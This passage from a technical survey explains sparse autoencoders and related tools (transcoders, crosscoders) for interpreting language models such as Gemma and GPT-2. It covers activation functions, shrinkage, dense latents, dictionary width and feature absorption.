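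Researchers have developed several relatives of the SAE, including the transcoder, which predicts an MLP's output from its input. A transcoder replaces the MLP's computation rather than describing its result, which makes connections between latents easier to trace. With ordinary SAEs, the MLP's nonlinear computation lies between the latents before and after it, whereas with transcoders, the direct connection between two latents in different layers is linear if the attention patterns are held fixed.

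Transcoders can be less accurate, however. Lieberum and colleagues trained one set on Gemma 2 2B and found that, at equal L0, the transcoders raised the model's loss more than SAEs on the MLP output did, whereas earlier researchers had found the opposite in GPT-2 small. They list several possible reasons, including that transcoders scale worse to modern models, that the JumpReLU activation function helps SAEs more, and that one of the two teams made a coding mistake. A user who switches from SAEs to transcoders in that suite therefore gets clearer connections but a less accurate approximation of the model.

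For Gemma Scope 2, McDougall and colleagues trained transcoders with and without a skip connection, which is a direct linear path from the input to the output:

$$\hat{y} = W_{dec}\,f(x) + b_{dec} + W_{skip}\,x$$

Here $x$ is the MLP's input, $\hat{y}$ is the predicted output, and $W_{skip}$ is an additional matrix of learned weights. Part of what an MLP does is roughly linear, such as rotating a feature from one direction to another. The skip term can handle this part, which the transcoder would otherwise have to use latents for. That leaves more latents to represent what the layer newly computes, and reconstruction improved at a given L0. However, whatever passes through $W_{skip}$ has no latent of its own for a user to look up.

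A crosscoder handles several layers at once. Those in Gemma Scope 2 cover four layers per model, the same four as the suite's full sweep. Each latent reads from one layer and helps rebuild the activations at that layer and any later ones:

$$\hat{x}_m = b_m + \sum_{l \le m} W_{l \to m}\, f_l(x_l)$$

In this formula, $f_l$ contains the latents that read layer $l$, and $W_{l \to m}$ contains the directions they write at layer $m$. One latent with four directions can therefore represent a concept that persists across all four layers, whereas separate SAEs would need four latents. McDougall and colleagues call these crosscoders "weakly causal" because no latent can use a later layer to reconstruct an earlier one.

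A cross-layer transcoder applies the same idea to computation. It predicts the MLP outputs of all layers from the MLP inputs of all layers, so one latent can account for a contribution that several MLPs make together.

| Tool | What it reads | What it produces | Gemma 3 models | Layers covered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAE | activations at one site | the same activations | all five sizes | every layer |
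| Transcoder | one MLP's input | that MLP's output | all five sizes | every layer |
| Crosscoder | activations at several layers | the same activations | all five sizes | four layers together |
| Cross-layer transcoder | MLP inputs at all layers | MLP outputs at all layers | 270M and 1B | every layer together |

McDougall and colleagues used attribution graphs to compare single-layer and cross-layer transcoders. An attribution graph shows which latents are active on a single prompt and how much each one contributes to others. Researchers prune it to the parts that matter for the predicted token. The published comparison uses the 1B chat model and the prompt "The National Data Authority (N", where the model presumably has to complete the abbreviation. The researchers counted how many latents they needed to account for a given share of the total influence on the prediction. The count was lower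 for cross-layer transcoders than for single-layer ones, and skip connections reduced it for both.

McDougall and colleagues say they generally found the same pattern as Anthropic, the AI company that introduced the method, but their published figure shows only this one prompt. A smaller graph is easier to read but not necessarily more accurate. We would expect a smaller graph if the cross-layer transcoder had merged duplicate latents, but also if it had left out real intermediate steps.

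Only the two smallest models have cross-layer transcoders, probably because larger models would require much more compute. The decoder needs weights for every pair of layers, so doubling the number of layers roughly quadruples the number of weights. For the 4B, 12B and 27B models, users can build graphs from single-layer transcoders, but a concept that three layers produce together may then appear as three nodes. Users have to judge whether those nodes belong together, without a cross-layer version for the same model to check against.

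The crosscoders only partly fill this gap. In the 4B model they cover layers 9, 17, 22 and 29, so they can show that a concept present at layer 17 is still there at layer 22, but they can't show what the layers in between did with it. McDougall and colleagues hope that multi-layer tools will help explain jailbreaks (prompts that get around a model's refusals) and cases where a model's written reasoning doesn't match how it reached its answer. Larger models probably show these behaviours in more interesting forms than a 1B model does, but the larger models don't have cross-layer transcoders.

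The multi-layer tools also may not be fully independent of the single-layer ones. McDougall and colleagues started each one from the weights of single-layer SAEs or transcoders to save training time. In the crosscoder they examined, the latents' directions were still fairly similar to their starting points at the end of training. They take this as a sign that the single-layer latents were already good approximations, but it could also mean that training didn't move the latents far from wherever they started. Finding the same latent in a crosscoder and a single-layer SAE from this suite is therefore weaker confirmation than finding it in two tools trained separately.

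### Training text and context length

An SAE learns a latent for a concept when the latent reduces reconstruction error on the training text. The narrowest SAEs in Gemma Scope train on 4 billion tokens, so they encounter a concept that occurs once in a million tokens about 4,000 times. A concept that occurs once in a hundred tokens appears 40 million times and has far more influence on what the SAE learns.

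Lieberum and colleagues measured their SAEs' delta loss on separate parts of the Pile to compare performance across different kinds of text. The SAEs did best on a set of mathematics problems, possibly because the text is formulaic. They did worst on Europarl, a collection of European Parliament proceedings in many languages. Lieberum and colleagues suspect this is because the SAEs' training text, which came from the pretraining mix of the first Gemma models, was mostly English. Confirming this would require training an SAE at the same site on multilingual text and checking whether the gap closed.

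Until then, we should be careful with negative findings about other languages in Gemma 2. Suppose a latent is active on English passages about courts but not on Portuguese ones. The model might represent the two separately, or it might use one feature for both that the SAE fails to detect in Portuguese because it was trained on little Portuguese text. The Gemma Scope 2 SAEs were at least trained on text with the same distribution as their model's pretraining data.

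Passage length also matters. Gao and colleagues used a context length of 64 tokens, so the model produced each activation from no more than a short paragraph of text. They acknowledge that this may be too short for GPT-4's most interesting behaviour to appear. If GPT-4 has a feature for a statement that contradicts something several pages earlier, their SAE could not have learned it, because no training passage was long enough to contain such a contradiction.

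Results from Gemma 2 9B support the idea that 64 tokens is short. Lieberum and colleagues measured reconstruction error at each position in sequences of 1,024 tokens. The error rose steeply over the first few tokens at all three sites. It levelled off only after about 100 tokens for attention SAEs, and more gradually still for residual stream SAEs. The researchers suggest that attention matters most when there is plenty of earlier text. If GPT-4 behaves similarly, its activations were still getting harder to reconstruct where OpenAI's training passages ended.

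Not every finding depends on the length of the training passages. The entity study's questions about players and films are each one sentence long, so 64 tokens would have been enough. Researchers studying how a model keeps track of a long conversation should look for a suite trained on longer passages.

### From base models to chat models

Most people use chat models, but many released SAEs were trained on base models. Applying a base-model SAE to a chat model is a reasonable shortcut if further training leaves most of the model's features intact.

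Kissane and colleagues (2024) found that SAEs from a base model also reconstruct the activations of its chat version well. Lieberum and colleagues, who cite this result, ran their own test on 1,024 responses from the 9B chat model. They replaced the chat model's residual-stream activations with reconstructions from either the base model's SAEs or SAEs they had trained on the chat model itself. The base SAEs raised the loss only slightly more than the chat SAEs did, but the gap was wider on the fraction of variance unexplained (FVU).

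To explain the difference, Lieberum and colleagues suggest that chat training mostly changes how strongly the model uses features it already has, while adding some chat-specific features that have little effect on predicting the next token. Missing the new features would raise the FVU but barely change the loss. If they are right, a low delta loss doesn't show that an SAE captures chat-specific features, such as those representing the model's own role as an assistant.

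The test also wouldn't reveal chat features that both sets of SAEs miss, and there could be some, because neither set learned from real conversations. The chat SAEs learned from the chat model's activations, but on the same pretraining documents as the base SAEs, with user-turn and model-turn markers added around them.

In the entity study, Ferrando and colleagues found latents in the base model, which had not been trained to decline to answer, and used them to control refusals in the chat model. This fits the idea that chat training repurposes existing features. But because they selected the latents using the base model, they could find only mechanisms that were already there, and would have missed any new feature for declining to answer that chat training had created.

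For the chat models in Gemma Scope 2, McDougall and colleagues took the finished base-model SAEs and continued training them on conversations. The users' messages came from two public collections, OpenAssistant and LMSYS-Chat-1M, and the Gemma models wrote the replies. Because each chat SAE starts as a copy of a base SAE, each latent has a natural counterpart in the other SAE, and researchers can compare the two directly. Both collections date from 2023, so they probably contain few examples of newer uses, such as long tasks in which a model operates software tools.

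This makes the suite convenient for studying what chat training does to a model, which McDougall and colleagues list among the open problems they hope it will help with. But the base and chat SAEs also differ in their training data. The base SAE was trained on pretraining text, while the chat SAE started from the base SAE and was trained further on conversations. If a latent for apologies becomes more specific in the chat SAE, the chat model may represent apologies differently, or the SAE may have been trained on many more of them. The shared starting point can also hide differences between the models, because a latent may look the same in both SAEs only because the further training barely changed it.

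We can separate these explanations by running a single SAE on both models, using the same conversations. If the base SAE's latent for apologies is much more active in the chat model than in the base model, the SAE and the text can't be the cause, because both are the same in the two runs. This works only for latents the base SAE has. For a latent that exists only in the chat SAE, we can run that SAE on the base model. If the latent is just as active there, the feature was probably present before chat training and the base SAE missed it.

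## Allowing for the activation function and its penalties

Two SAEs given the same activations can differ in which latents are active because their makers chose different activation functions. The activation function determines which of the encoder's values are kept, and a penalty during training usually reduces either their number or their size. These choices affect how strong a concept must be for a user to see it, and whether a concept present on most tokens can have a latent.

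### Three rules for activating a latent

Let $v = W_{enc}\,x + b_{enc}$ be the values before the activation function. The oldest rule, ReLU, keeps every positive value, and its makers add a penalty on the sum of the activations, known as the L1 penalty:

$$f_i = \max(0, v_i) \qquad \text{loss} = \|x - \hat{x}\|^2 + \lambda \sum_i f_i$$

TopK keeps the $k$ largest values on each token and sets the rest to zero. It needs no sparsity penalty, because the rule itself fixes how many latents are active:

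$$f_i = v_i \text{ if } v_i \text{ is among the } k \text{ largest, otherwise } 0 \qquad \text{loss} = \|x - \hat{x}\|^2$$

JumpReLU keeps a value only if it exceeds a threshold $\theta_i$, which training sets separately for each latent. The penalty is a flat charge for every active latent, as in the "Paris" example, and is known as the L0 penalty:

$$f_i = v_i \text{ if } v_i > \theta_i, \text{ otherwise } 0 \qquad \text{loss} = \|x - \hat{x}\|^2 + \lambda \times (\text{number of active latents})$$

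OpenAI used TopK for both GPT-2 small and GPT-4, and Google DeepMind used JumpReLU for both Gemma Scope suites. ReLU SAEs are still in use. *Rational Sparse Autoencoder* (Yin, Townsend and colleagues, 2026) used Joseph Bloom's SAEs for GPT-2 small as its ReLU example.

| Activation function | Active latents per token | Sparsity penalty | Released SAEs |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | varies | on the size of activations (L1) | Bloom's, for GPT-2 small |
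| TopK | always $k$ | none | OpenAI's, for GPT-2 small and GPT-4 |
| JumpReLU | varies | on the number of active latents (L0) | Gemma Scope and Gemma Scope 2 |

Several comparisons include a fourth design, the Gated SAE. One part of its encoder determines whether a latent is active, and another estimates how strongly. *Jumping Ahead* (Rajamanoharan, Lieberum et al., 2024), which introduced JumpReLU SAEs, notes that when the two parts share weights, a Gated SAE computes the same function as a JumpReLU SAE. They then differ only in training, where Gated SAEs use an L1 penalty.

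### Shrinkage

The L1 penalty makes activations too small. Suppose a concept is present with strength $x = 1$, a single latent represents it with activation $z$, and $\lambda = 0.2$. Training minimizes

$$(x - z)^2 + \lambda z$$

The correct activation, $z = 1$, has no reconstruction error but a penalty of 0.2. Lowering $z$ to 0.9 adds an error of 0.01 and cuts the penalty to 0.18, for a total of 0.19. This is the minimum, since the derivative of the loss is zero at $z = x - \lambda/2$. The SAE therefore gives 0.9 for a concept whose strength is 1.

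Every active latent loses 0.1, so weak concepts lose the largest share of their strength. A strength of 0.3 becomes 0.2, and any strength of 0.1 or less becomes 0.

TopK has no penalty, so the best value for an active latent is 1. With JumpReLU, the penalty is 0.2 whether $z$ is 1 or 0.9, so shrinking the activation would only add error. But this fixed penalty sets the activations of weak concepts to zero. Activating a latent at strength $x$ removes an error of $x^2$, which exceeds the penalty only if $x$ is above about 0.45. A concept with strength 0.3 would therefore give an activation of 0.2 in the ReLU SAE and 0 in the JumpReLU one. The exact cut-offs depend on $\lambda$, which makers set differently for the two penalties, but the pattern is general.

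ReLU SAEs underestimate activations for a second reason. Suppose the encoder's value for a "France" latent is 3 on text about France and 0.4 on unrelated text, where a few overlapping directions add up. ReLU keeps both values, so the latent is wrongly active on the unrelated text. Lowering the offset by 0.5 removes this false activation but also reduces the 3 to 2.5. A JumpReLU threshold of 0.5 removes the 0.4 and leaves the 3 unchanged.

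Gao and colleagues checked for shrinkage in trained SAEs. They kept the decoder and the set of active latents fixed, and searched for the activations that best reconstructed each vector. For ReLU SAEs, the best activations were larger on average than the encoder's, while TopK SAEs showed no such bias. Correcting the activations closed only part of the reconstruction gap between the two designs, so the ReLU SAEs must also have had worse directions or picked worse latents.

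Activation strengths from a ReLU suite are systematically too low, so they aren't comparable with strengths from a TopK or JumpReLU suite. Part of a ReLU SAE's reconstruction error also comes from underestimating concepts it detects rather than from missing others.

### A fixed count or a learned threshold

TopK with $k = 32$ activates 32 latents for every token, whether it is a comma in a recipe or a key word in a legal argument. If the comma needs only ten, the other 22 are simply the next in the ranking, and a user may read meaning into them. If the legal term needs 60, 28 are left out. Gao and colleagues themselves call the fixed count "likely suboptimal" and would prefer to fix only the average number of active latents.

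In a TopK SAE, whether a latent is active also depends on the values of the other latents. With k = 32, a "France" latent with a value of 0.8 might rank 20th on one token and 40th on another, so it would be active only on the first, even though the evidence for France is equally strong on both. If an experiment edits a prompt and records which latents turn off, a TopK latent can turn off because the edit raised other latents above it, while a JumpReLU latent turns off only if its own value falls below its threshold.

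Users can change the fixed count, $k$, after training, but reconstruction may suffer. Gao and colleagues found that the error kept falling for values slightly above the trained $k$, then became substantially worse, which they describe as a kind of overfitting to $k$. The effect on the language model's loss was milder. Training on both $k$ and $4k$ at once fixed the problem but made reconstruction slightly worse at $k$.

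Some releases let users run a TopK SAE with a single fixed threshold instead of ranking the latents. According to Yin and colleagues, the TopK SAEs distributed with SAEBench store such a threshold, which is the $k$-th largest value averaged over many tokens. With the threshold, the average number of active latents stays about the same, but the latents active on a particular token can change. Anyone who reports a finding from a TopK SAE should say which rule they used.

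JumpReLU avoids the fixed count, but its thresholds are harder to train. A tiny change in a threshold usually changes nothing at all on a given token, because no value lies exactly at the cut-off, so the ordinary gradient is zero. Rajamanoharan and colleagues get around this by working with the average loss over all tokens, which does change smoothly:

$$\frac{\partial\,(\text{average loss})}{\partial \theta_i} = \big(G_i - \lambda\big)\,p_i(\theta_i)$$

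Here $p_i(\theta_i)$ measures how often the latent's value falls close to its threshold, and $G_i$ is the average reconstruction benefit of activating the latent when its value is exactly at the threshold. Training estimates both from tokens whose values lie in a narrow window around $\theta_i$. The threshold stops moving when $G_i = \lambda$, where the weakest activations the SAE keeps improve reconstruction, on average, by just enough to offset the penalty. In the one-latent example above, it stops at 0.45.

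When a Gemma Scope latent is inactive, the concept may be absent, or it may be present but too weak to justify the sparsity penalty its developers chose. Someone who has downloaded the SAE can tell these cases apart by computing the latent's pre-activation $v_i$ and comparing it with the threshold $\theta_i$. A value just below the threshold on every relevant text suggests that the latent does respond to the concept.

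### Which activation function reconstructs best

Both developers compared the designs before building their suites, and each favoured its own. On GPT-2 small, Gao and colleagues found that TopK reconstructed activations better than ReLU at the same L0, and that its lead grew with the number of latents. TopK was about level with Gated SAEs on reconstruction but ahead of all the alternatives on the language model's loss. It also did better than ProLU, which applies a threshold as JumpReLU does but trains it with a different approximation to the gradient. That result doesn't apply to Gemma Scope, because Rajamanoharan and colleagues changed the training method.

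Rajamanoharan and colleagues compared SAEs with 131,072 latents at all three sites of layers 9, 20 and 31 of Gemma 2 9B. JumpReLU reconstructed better than Gated SAEs at every level of sparsity, and as well as TopK or slightly better. Developers probably tune their own method more carefully than its rivals, which could explain JumpReLU's small lead over TopK. Gao and colleagues used different language models and training code. Only they included plain ReLU, and it reconstructed worse than all the newer designs they tried.

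Better reconstruction might have made latents harder to understand. To test this, the Google DeepMind team asked people to rate latents from JumpReLU, TopK and Gated SAEs, and separately had a language model write explanations and predict activations from those explanations. Lieberum and colleagues, who reproduce the results in the Gemma Scope paper, see "little discernible difference" between the three on either test. ReLU was not in the comparison. The raters judged individual latents drawn from each SAE, so the result concerns the average latent, which was about equally readable in all three. The SAEs could still contain latents for different concepts.

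Some evidence suggests that ReLU latents are less clean than TopK latents. One study compared TopK and ReLU SAEs with the same width and similar L0, describing each latent by short patterns of words that activate it. The patterns for TopK latents matched more than 1.5 times as large a share of the tokens on which the latent was active, with only slightly more false alarms. Gao and colleagues, who ran the study, take this to mean that ReLU latents have more stray activations that don't fit any simple pattern.

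Comparing released suites can't isolate the effect of the activation function, because the suites also differ in language model and training text. SAEBench helps because it includes matched ReLU, TopK and JumpReLU SAEs. Yin and colleagues used SAEBench's SAEs for two language models, along with Bloom's and OpenAI's SAEs for GPT-2 small, to measure how much accuracy SAEs lose by having a fixed activation function. They copied each trained SAE, replaced its activation function with a ratio of two polynomials with trainable coefficients, and trained the whole copy a little further while holding L0 constant. The change adds 20 parameters to an SAE and takes 4 to 25 minutes on one consumer graphics card.

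Reconstruction and the language model's loss both improved for all three kinds of SAE on all three language models. For the ReLU SAEs, a control run showed that most of the gain came from the new activation function rather than from the extra training. When tested on classifying texts, the latents showed no loss of accuracy. Yin and colleagues also prove that their design can always do at least as well as ReLU, but their proofs for JumpReLU and TopK need further assumptions about the data.

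A user could upgrade a released SAE this way with little compute. But the extra training also adjusts the encoder and decoder, so latent 500 in the upgraded SAE may not represent quite the same thing as it did in the original, and the user would need to recheck the explanations on Neuronpedia.

### What each rule assumes about concepts

Average scores can hide that different SAEs miss different concepts. *Projecting Assumptions* (Hindupur, Lubana et al., 2025) argues that each activation function works well only for concepts arranged in a certain way, and that switching functions can reveal new concepts or hide old ones.

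A ReLU or JumpReLU latent is active when a weighted sum of the activation vector's entries passes a cut-off, so the region of activation space where it is active is everything on one side of a flat boundary. A single latent can therefore match a concept exactly only if a flat boundary separates the tokens that have the concept from all the others.

Suppose a model represented the size of objects by position along one direction, with small objects at 1, medium at 2 and large at 3. A latent with a cut-off of 2.5 picks out the large objects, and a latent pointing the other way, with a suitable offset, picks out the small ones. No single latent picks out only the medium ones, because a latent is active for everything on one side of a flat boundary, and any side that includes medium objects also includes small or large ones.

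With TopK, latents compete, so the regions have more complicated shapes. But if we ignore offsets, doubling an activation vector doubles all the encoder's values and leaves their ranking unchanged. TopK can therefore separate concepts by the vector's angle but not by its length, and would activate the same latents for all three sizes. It also builds in the assumption that every concept needs the same number of latents, whereas some concepts may occupy one dimension and others many.

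Hindupur and colleagues tested these predictions on artificial data in which each cluster of points stood for a concept. They scored latents by F1, which combines what share of a concept's points a latent catches with what share of its activations are correct. In two dimensions, the best ReLU and JumpReLU latents scored 1 on a cluster that a straight line could separate from the rest, but at most 0.5 on a cluster that no straight line could separate. TopK did moderately badly on both.

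A second experiment used five clusters that varied in 6, 14, 30, 62 and 126 dimensions of a 128-dimensional space. TopK explained 80% of a cluster's variance only once $k$ was larger than the cluster's dimension. The other designs used more latents for the more complex clusters and reconstructed nearly all of the five well.

They also built their own SAE, SpaDE, whose latents respond to an input's distance from learned points. It scored 1 on both clusters in the two-dimensional test. In a small transformer trained on an artificial grammar, its best latents matched parts of speech perfectly, while ReLU and JumpReLU latents did less well. They found similar differences in a vision model. They don't present SpaDE as the best design for every purpose, because it too relies on an assumption, that distance separates concepts.

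It is uncertain how much of this applies to Gemma Scope. Each point in these experiments belongs to one concept, whereas a token in a language model has many at once. The dictionaries were also small, with 200 latents in the vision test. A dictionary with 16,384 latents or more has other ways to represent a concept like "medium". One latent could have a cut-off of 1.5 and another 2.5, so that medium objects would activate only the first. Someone searching for a single "medium" latent wouldn't find one, even though the two latents together would identify medium objects.

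The best-known candidates in real language models are the circles that the days of the week and the months may form. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (2026), a follow-up to this work, distinguishes two ways for an SAE to capture such a shape. A group of latents can together span the plane that contains the circle, which treats concepts as directions, or individual latents can mark places along the circle, which treats concepts as points. Current suites assume directions, so a user who looks up "Tuesday" might find several latents that are each active on part of the week and only jointly identify the day.

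Latents in OpenAI's SAEs also can't depend on a vector's original length, because Gao and colleagues normalized every input to length 1. Gemma Scope scales all vectors at a site by the same number, which preserves differences in length. This may matter little in practice, since GPT-2's own layers also rescale the vector before using it. But a Gemma Scope suite is the better choice for anyone who suspects that a model uses vector length to represent something.

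### Latents that are active on many tokens

A dense latent is active on a large share of tokens, usually defined as more than 10%. SAEs are meant to explain each token with a few rare concepts, so dense latents look like a failure. The penalty a suite's makers chose strongly affects whether the suite contains any.

Lieberum and colleagues counted how often each latent was active in Gemma Scope SAEs of six widths. Most latents were active less often in wider SAEs, but a cluster of extremely frequent ones remained at every width. Other researchers have seen the same cluster in TopK SAEs but not in Gated ones. The L1 penalty in Gated SAEs probably explains the difference. It grows with the strength of the activation, so it heavily penalizes a latent with large values on most tokens, while JumpReLU's penalty is the same for strong and weak activations.

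Rajamanoharan and colleagues report that dense latents make up less than 0.06% of a JumpReLU SAE with 131,072 latents, which is fewer than 80. They still account for a large share of L0, because L0 is the sum of all the latents' frequencies. If 60 latents are each active on a quarter of tokens, they add 15 active latents to the average token. In an SAE with an L0 of 50, that would be 30% of the active latents a user sees on a typical token.

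For Gemma Scope 2, McDougall and colleagues added a second penalty on high-frequency latents, estimating each latent's frequency from the current batch of tokens during training. With an aggressive version of this penalty, they could remove every latent active on more than 10% of tokens, which they checked on 50,000 sequences of 1,024 tokens.

They justify removing dense latents by arguing that rarer latents tend to be easier to interpret. They showed a language model texts on which a latent was active and texts on which it wasn't, and asked for an explanation. The model then used the explanation to sort further texts into the same two groups. On the SAEs for Gemma 3 1B, the more frequent latents scored only slightly lower. Rajamanoharan and colleagues had also found highly frequent latents harder to interpret in the earlier JumpReLU SAEs, though less so in sparser ones.

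### Evidence that dense latents reflect the model

*Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs* (Sun, Stolfo and colleagues, 2025) argues for keeping dense latents. One co-author, Senthooran Rajamanoharan, developed the JumpReLU SAE and worked on both Gemma Scope suites, so this isn't simply a dispute between rival groups.

Sun and colleagues first tested whether dense latents come from the training procedure or from the model. They took an SAE on layer 25 of Gemma 2 2B, deleted the directions its dense latents span from the model's activations, and trained a new SAE on what was left. If the training procedure produced dense latents, new ones should have appeared, but almost none did. When they instead deleted the directions of an equal number of ordinary latents, the new SAE had dense latents as before. Training for longer didn't remove dense latents either.

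They also found that dense latents mostly come in pairs with nearly opposite directions. An SAE's activations can't be negative, so if the model uses a direction in both senses, with values such as +2 on some tokens and −2 on others, the SAE needs one latent for each sign. To measure this, they gave each latent a score:

$$s_i = \max_{j \ne i}\; \text{sim}(\text{enc}_i, \text{enc}_j) \cdot \text{sim}(\text{dec}_i, \text{dec}_j)$$

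Here sim is the cosine similarity, which is −1 for opposite directions. If two latents have a similarity of −0.95 in both the encoder and the decoder, the product is about 0.9. Most latents active on more than 30% of tokens scored above 0.9. A user who finds one should look for its partner, because the two together describe a single quantity.

Using Gemma Scope SAEs at every layer of the 2B model, Sun and colleagues identified several kinds of dense latent:

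- Some track position, such as the distance from the start of the sentence, paragraph or text. A model always needs this information, for instance to predict when a sentence will end.
- Some in early layers are active mainly on nouns, verbs, adjectives and adverbs.
- Some in the last layer raise or lower the probability of all next words that begin with a certain letter. These make up about 20% of the dense latents there.
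- Some affect how confident the prediction is.

Latents of the last kind can look meaningless because they lie along directions that have almost no direct effect on which word the model predicts. They still affect how certain the prediction is. The model divides the whole vector by its size before the final step, so a large value in one of these directions makes everything else smaller and the prediction less certain. These latents make up 40% of the dense ones at layer 25. Removing the direction of one of them, latent 14325, changed the model's uncertainty far more than removing random latents did. Most of the effect disappeared when the researchers stopped the model from recalculating the vector's size.

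Another group of latents, in the middle layers, raises doubts about how researchers measure interpretability. Latents 7541 and 2009 at layer 12 are a pair that seems to track which of two topics a passage is on. In one text they separate facts about a casino from the search for a buyer, and in another they separate healthcare from a press conference. When Sun and colleagues steered the model towards one latent of the pair, the continuation usually moved to the topic that latent had marked in that text. A language model judging the results found about 4% of cases unclear when it compared them with examples from the same text, and 71% when the examples came from other texts.

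An automated test like the one McDougall and colleagues used would score such latents badly, since it depends on finding one explanation that fits all texts. If these latents really take their meaning from the passage, we should expect a low score, and it isn't a good reason to remove them. However, Sun and colleagues say they can't rule out that the pair represents some general property that is merely hard to describe.

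They also note that they explained fewer than half of the dense latents they found, and that some of the rest may be noisy mixtures of rare concepts. Because dense latents are so often active together, an SAE could also cover the right set of directions but divide it up wrongly, as with the two latents that shared a single "French capital" feature. The deletion experiment shows that the model constantly uses some directions, but not that each dense latent corresponds to one feature.

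McDougall and colleagues may be right that many dense latents are poor units to work with, and Sun and colleagues may also be right that removing them discards real information. A frequency penalty doesn't change the language model, so if Gemma 3 represents every token's position, an SAE without dense latents must either split that information among many rarer latents, each covering a narrow range of positions, or leave it in the reconstruction error. Neither group has tested which happens.

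The penalty mostly helps people studying topics, names or refusals, because it removes hard-to-read entries from the list of active latents. It hinders research on position, confidence or the current topic of a passage. A researcher who found such latents in Gemma Scope but not in Gemma Scope 2 couldn't conclude that Gemma 3 works differently from Gemma 2. The difference could come from the penalty, or from the newer suite's Matryoshka training, which makes one dictionary work at several sizes.

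Researchers can check the case of confidence without an SAE. Sun and colleagues found the relevant directions from the matrix that turns the model's final vector into a score for each possible next word. That matrix is part of the language model's published weights, so a researcher could compute the same directions for Gemma 3, remove them from its activations and measure whether its uncertainty changes.

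## Choosing the dictionary size

At most layers of Gemma 3, Gemma Scope 2 offers SAEs with either 16,384 or 262,144 latents. The larger dictionary reconstructs activations better and has room for rarer concepts. But as the width grows, general latents tend to split into narrower ones or stop firing on some inputs that fit their concept, so a latent that works well at one width may have no good equivalent at another.

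### What extra latents buy

Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, trained eight SAEs on the residual stream at layer 8 of GPT-2 small. They used the same text and sparsity penalty each time and doubled the width at each step. Five of the eight are shown here:

| Width | L0 | Average squared error |
|---|---|---|
| 768 | 35.2 | 2.72 |
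| 3,072 | 42.4 | 1.89 |
| 12,288 | 43.9 | 1.46 |
| 49,152 | 42.4 | 1.21 |
| 98,304 | 43.9 | 1.14 |

From 3,072 latents upwards, L0 hardly changes, so the improvement comes from having more latents to choose from rather than from using more of them at once. The gains also shrink, as the first doubling, from 768 to 1,536, cut the error by 0.50 and the last cut it by 0.07. Gao and colleagues describe this kind of decline with a scaling law.

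Wider SAEs can also have latents for rarer concepts. At an L0 of 50, the average latent is active on about one token in 330 in an SAE with 16,384 latents, and on about one in 10,500 in an SAE with 524,288. Researchers at Anthropic found that a large SAE had latents for individual chemical elements that a smaller one didn't have.

But some of the new latents represent things the smaller SAE already captured. Bricken and colleagues found a latent for base64, a way of writing data as a string of letters and digits. In a larger SAE, it was replaced by three latents, one for the letters, one for the digits and one for base64 that encodes ordinary text. This effect, called feature splitting, isn't necessarily a problem, because someone studying base64 can use the three latents together if they know about all of them.

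Latents can also combine. Leask and colleagues give the example of a model that represents three colours and three shapes. A small SAE can learn six latents, one for each colour and shape, and use two of them for a blue square. A larger SAE can learn a latent for each of the nine combinations and use only one per object, which is sparser. It then has no latent for "blue", although the model has a feature for it.

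### Gemma Scope's ladder of widths

To study these changes, Lieberum and colleagues trained Gemma Scope SAEs at six widths, from 16,384 to 524,288, on layer 12 of the 2B model and layer 20 of the 9B model. They used the same set of sparsity penalties at every width. Delta loss at a given L0 improves with width, but they warn that the sparsity penalty may encourage wide SAEs to learn common combinations of features they already have, and that nobody knows whether this helps or harms practical uses.

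To find a latent's counterpart in a larger dictionary, we can take its decoder direction in the 16,384-latent SAE, look for similar directions in the 32,768-latent one, and run the same texts through both. If one latent in the larger SAE has a similar direction and is active on the same texts, the larger SAE has kept the concept. If several latents are each active on part of the texts, the concept has split. If a close match is inactive on some of the texts, we need to find out which latents are active there instead.

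The SAEs in the ladder differ in more than width. The narrowest trained on half as much text as the other five widths, so a latent that first appears at 32,768 might be partly due to the extra training. The same penalty can also produce a slightly different L0 at each width. Lieberum and colleagues used a different range of penalties for the million-latent SAEs at these layers and don't count them as part of the ladder.

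With the two dictionary widths that Gemma Scope 2 has at every layer, researchers can tell that a latent has split, but not at which width it split.

### How a general latent develops gaps

Suppose a language model has a feature for text about France, present on 10% of tokens, and another for the Eiffel Tower, present on 1% and only ever within text about France. Their directions, $f$ and $e$, are perpendicular and have length 1. A token about the Eiffel Tower then has the activation vector $f + e$, other text about France has $f$, and all other text has zero. An SAE with two latents can represent this in two ways:

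| | Active on other text about France (9% of tokens) | Active on the Eiffel Tower (1% of tokens) | Average active latents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate latents | "France" | "France" and "Eiffel Tower" | 0.09 + 2 × 0.01 = 0.11 |
| Absorption | "France" | "Eiffel Tower" | 0.09 + 0.01 = 0.10 |

In the second row, the "Eiffel Tower" latent has the decoder direction $f + e$, so it rebuilds the whole vector by itself. The "France" latent has the encoder direction $f - e$, so its value is 1 on ordinary text about France and 1 − 1 = 0 on the Eiffel Tower. Reconstruction is perfect in both rows, but the second uses fewer latents, so its loss is lower under any penalty on active latents.

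The "France" latent is now inactive on a tenth of all text about France. Its stored examples on Neuronpedia would not show this. Comparing the latent's value with its threshold doesn't reveal it either, because the value is zero on text about the Eiffel Tower.

A wider dictionary makes this worse. If it has room for four more latents like "Eiffel Tower", each covering a different 1% of tokens, the "France" latent could lose half of its cases. If narrow latents took over all of its cases, the concept would have split completely, with no general "France" latent left.

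Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024), in *A is for Absorption*, named the effect and proved that it lowers the loss of a ReLU SAE. Their proof lets the amount of absorption, $\delta$, vary from 0 (none) to 1 (complete). With the frequencies above, the average sum of the two activations, which the L1 penalty charges for, is

$$0.01\,(2 - \delta) + 0.09$$

The sparsity penalty falls steadily from 0.11 to 0.10 as absorption increases, so even slight absorption reduces the loss, and training can increase it gradually. TopK SAEs have no such penalty, but absorption frees one of their $k$ places for another latent. Chanin and colleagues also found absorption in artificial data with a BatchTopK SAE, which fixes the average number of active latents over a batch instead of the number on each token.

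Absorption can occur even when the specific concept doesn't fall strictly within the general one. In another artificial test, the specific feature appeared without the general one 5% of the time. The general latent's activation was 1.00 when its feature was present alone and 0.67 when both were present, although the general feature's true strength was the same. Chanin and colleagues call this partial absorption. The latent is still active, but a user who reads its activation as the strength of the concept would be misled.

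### First letters in Gemma Scope

Chanin and colleagues looked for absorption in real SAEs using the first letter of a word, because they knew the right answer for every token. They gave Gemma 2 2B prompts with a few solved examples, such as "tartan has the first letter: T", followed by a new word, and recorded the activation vector on that word. They used Gemma Scope's residual-stream SAEs with 16,384 and 65,536 latents.

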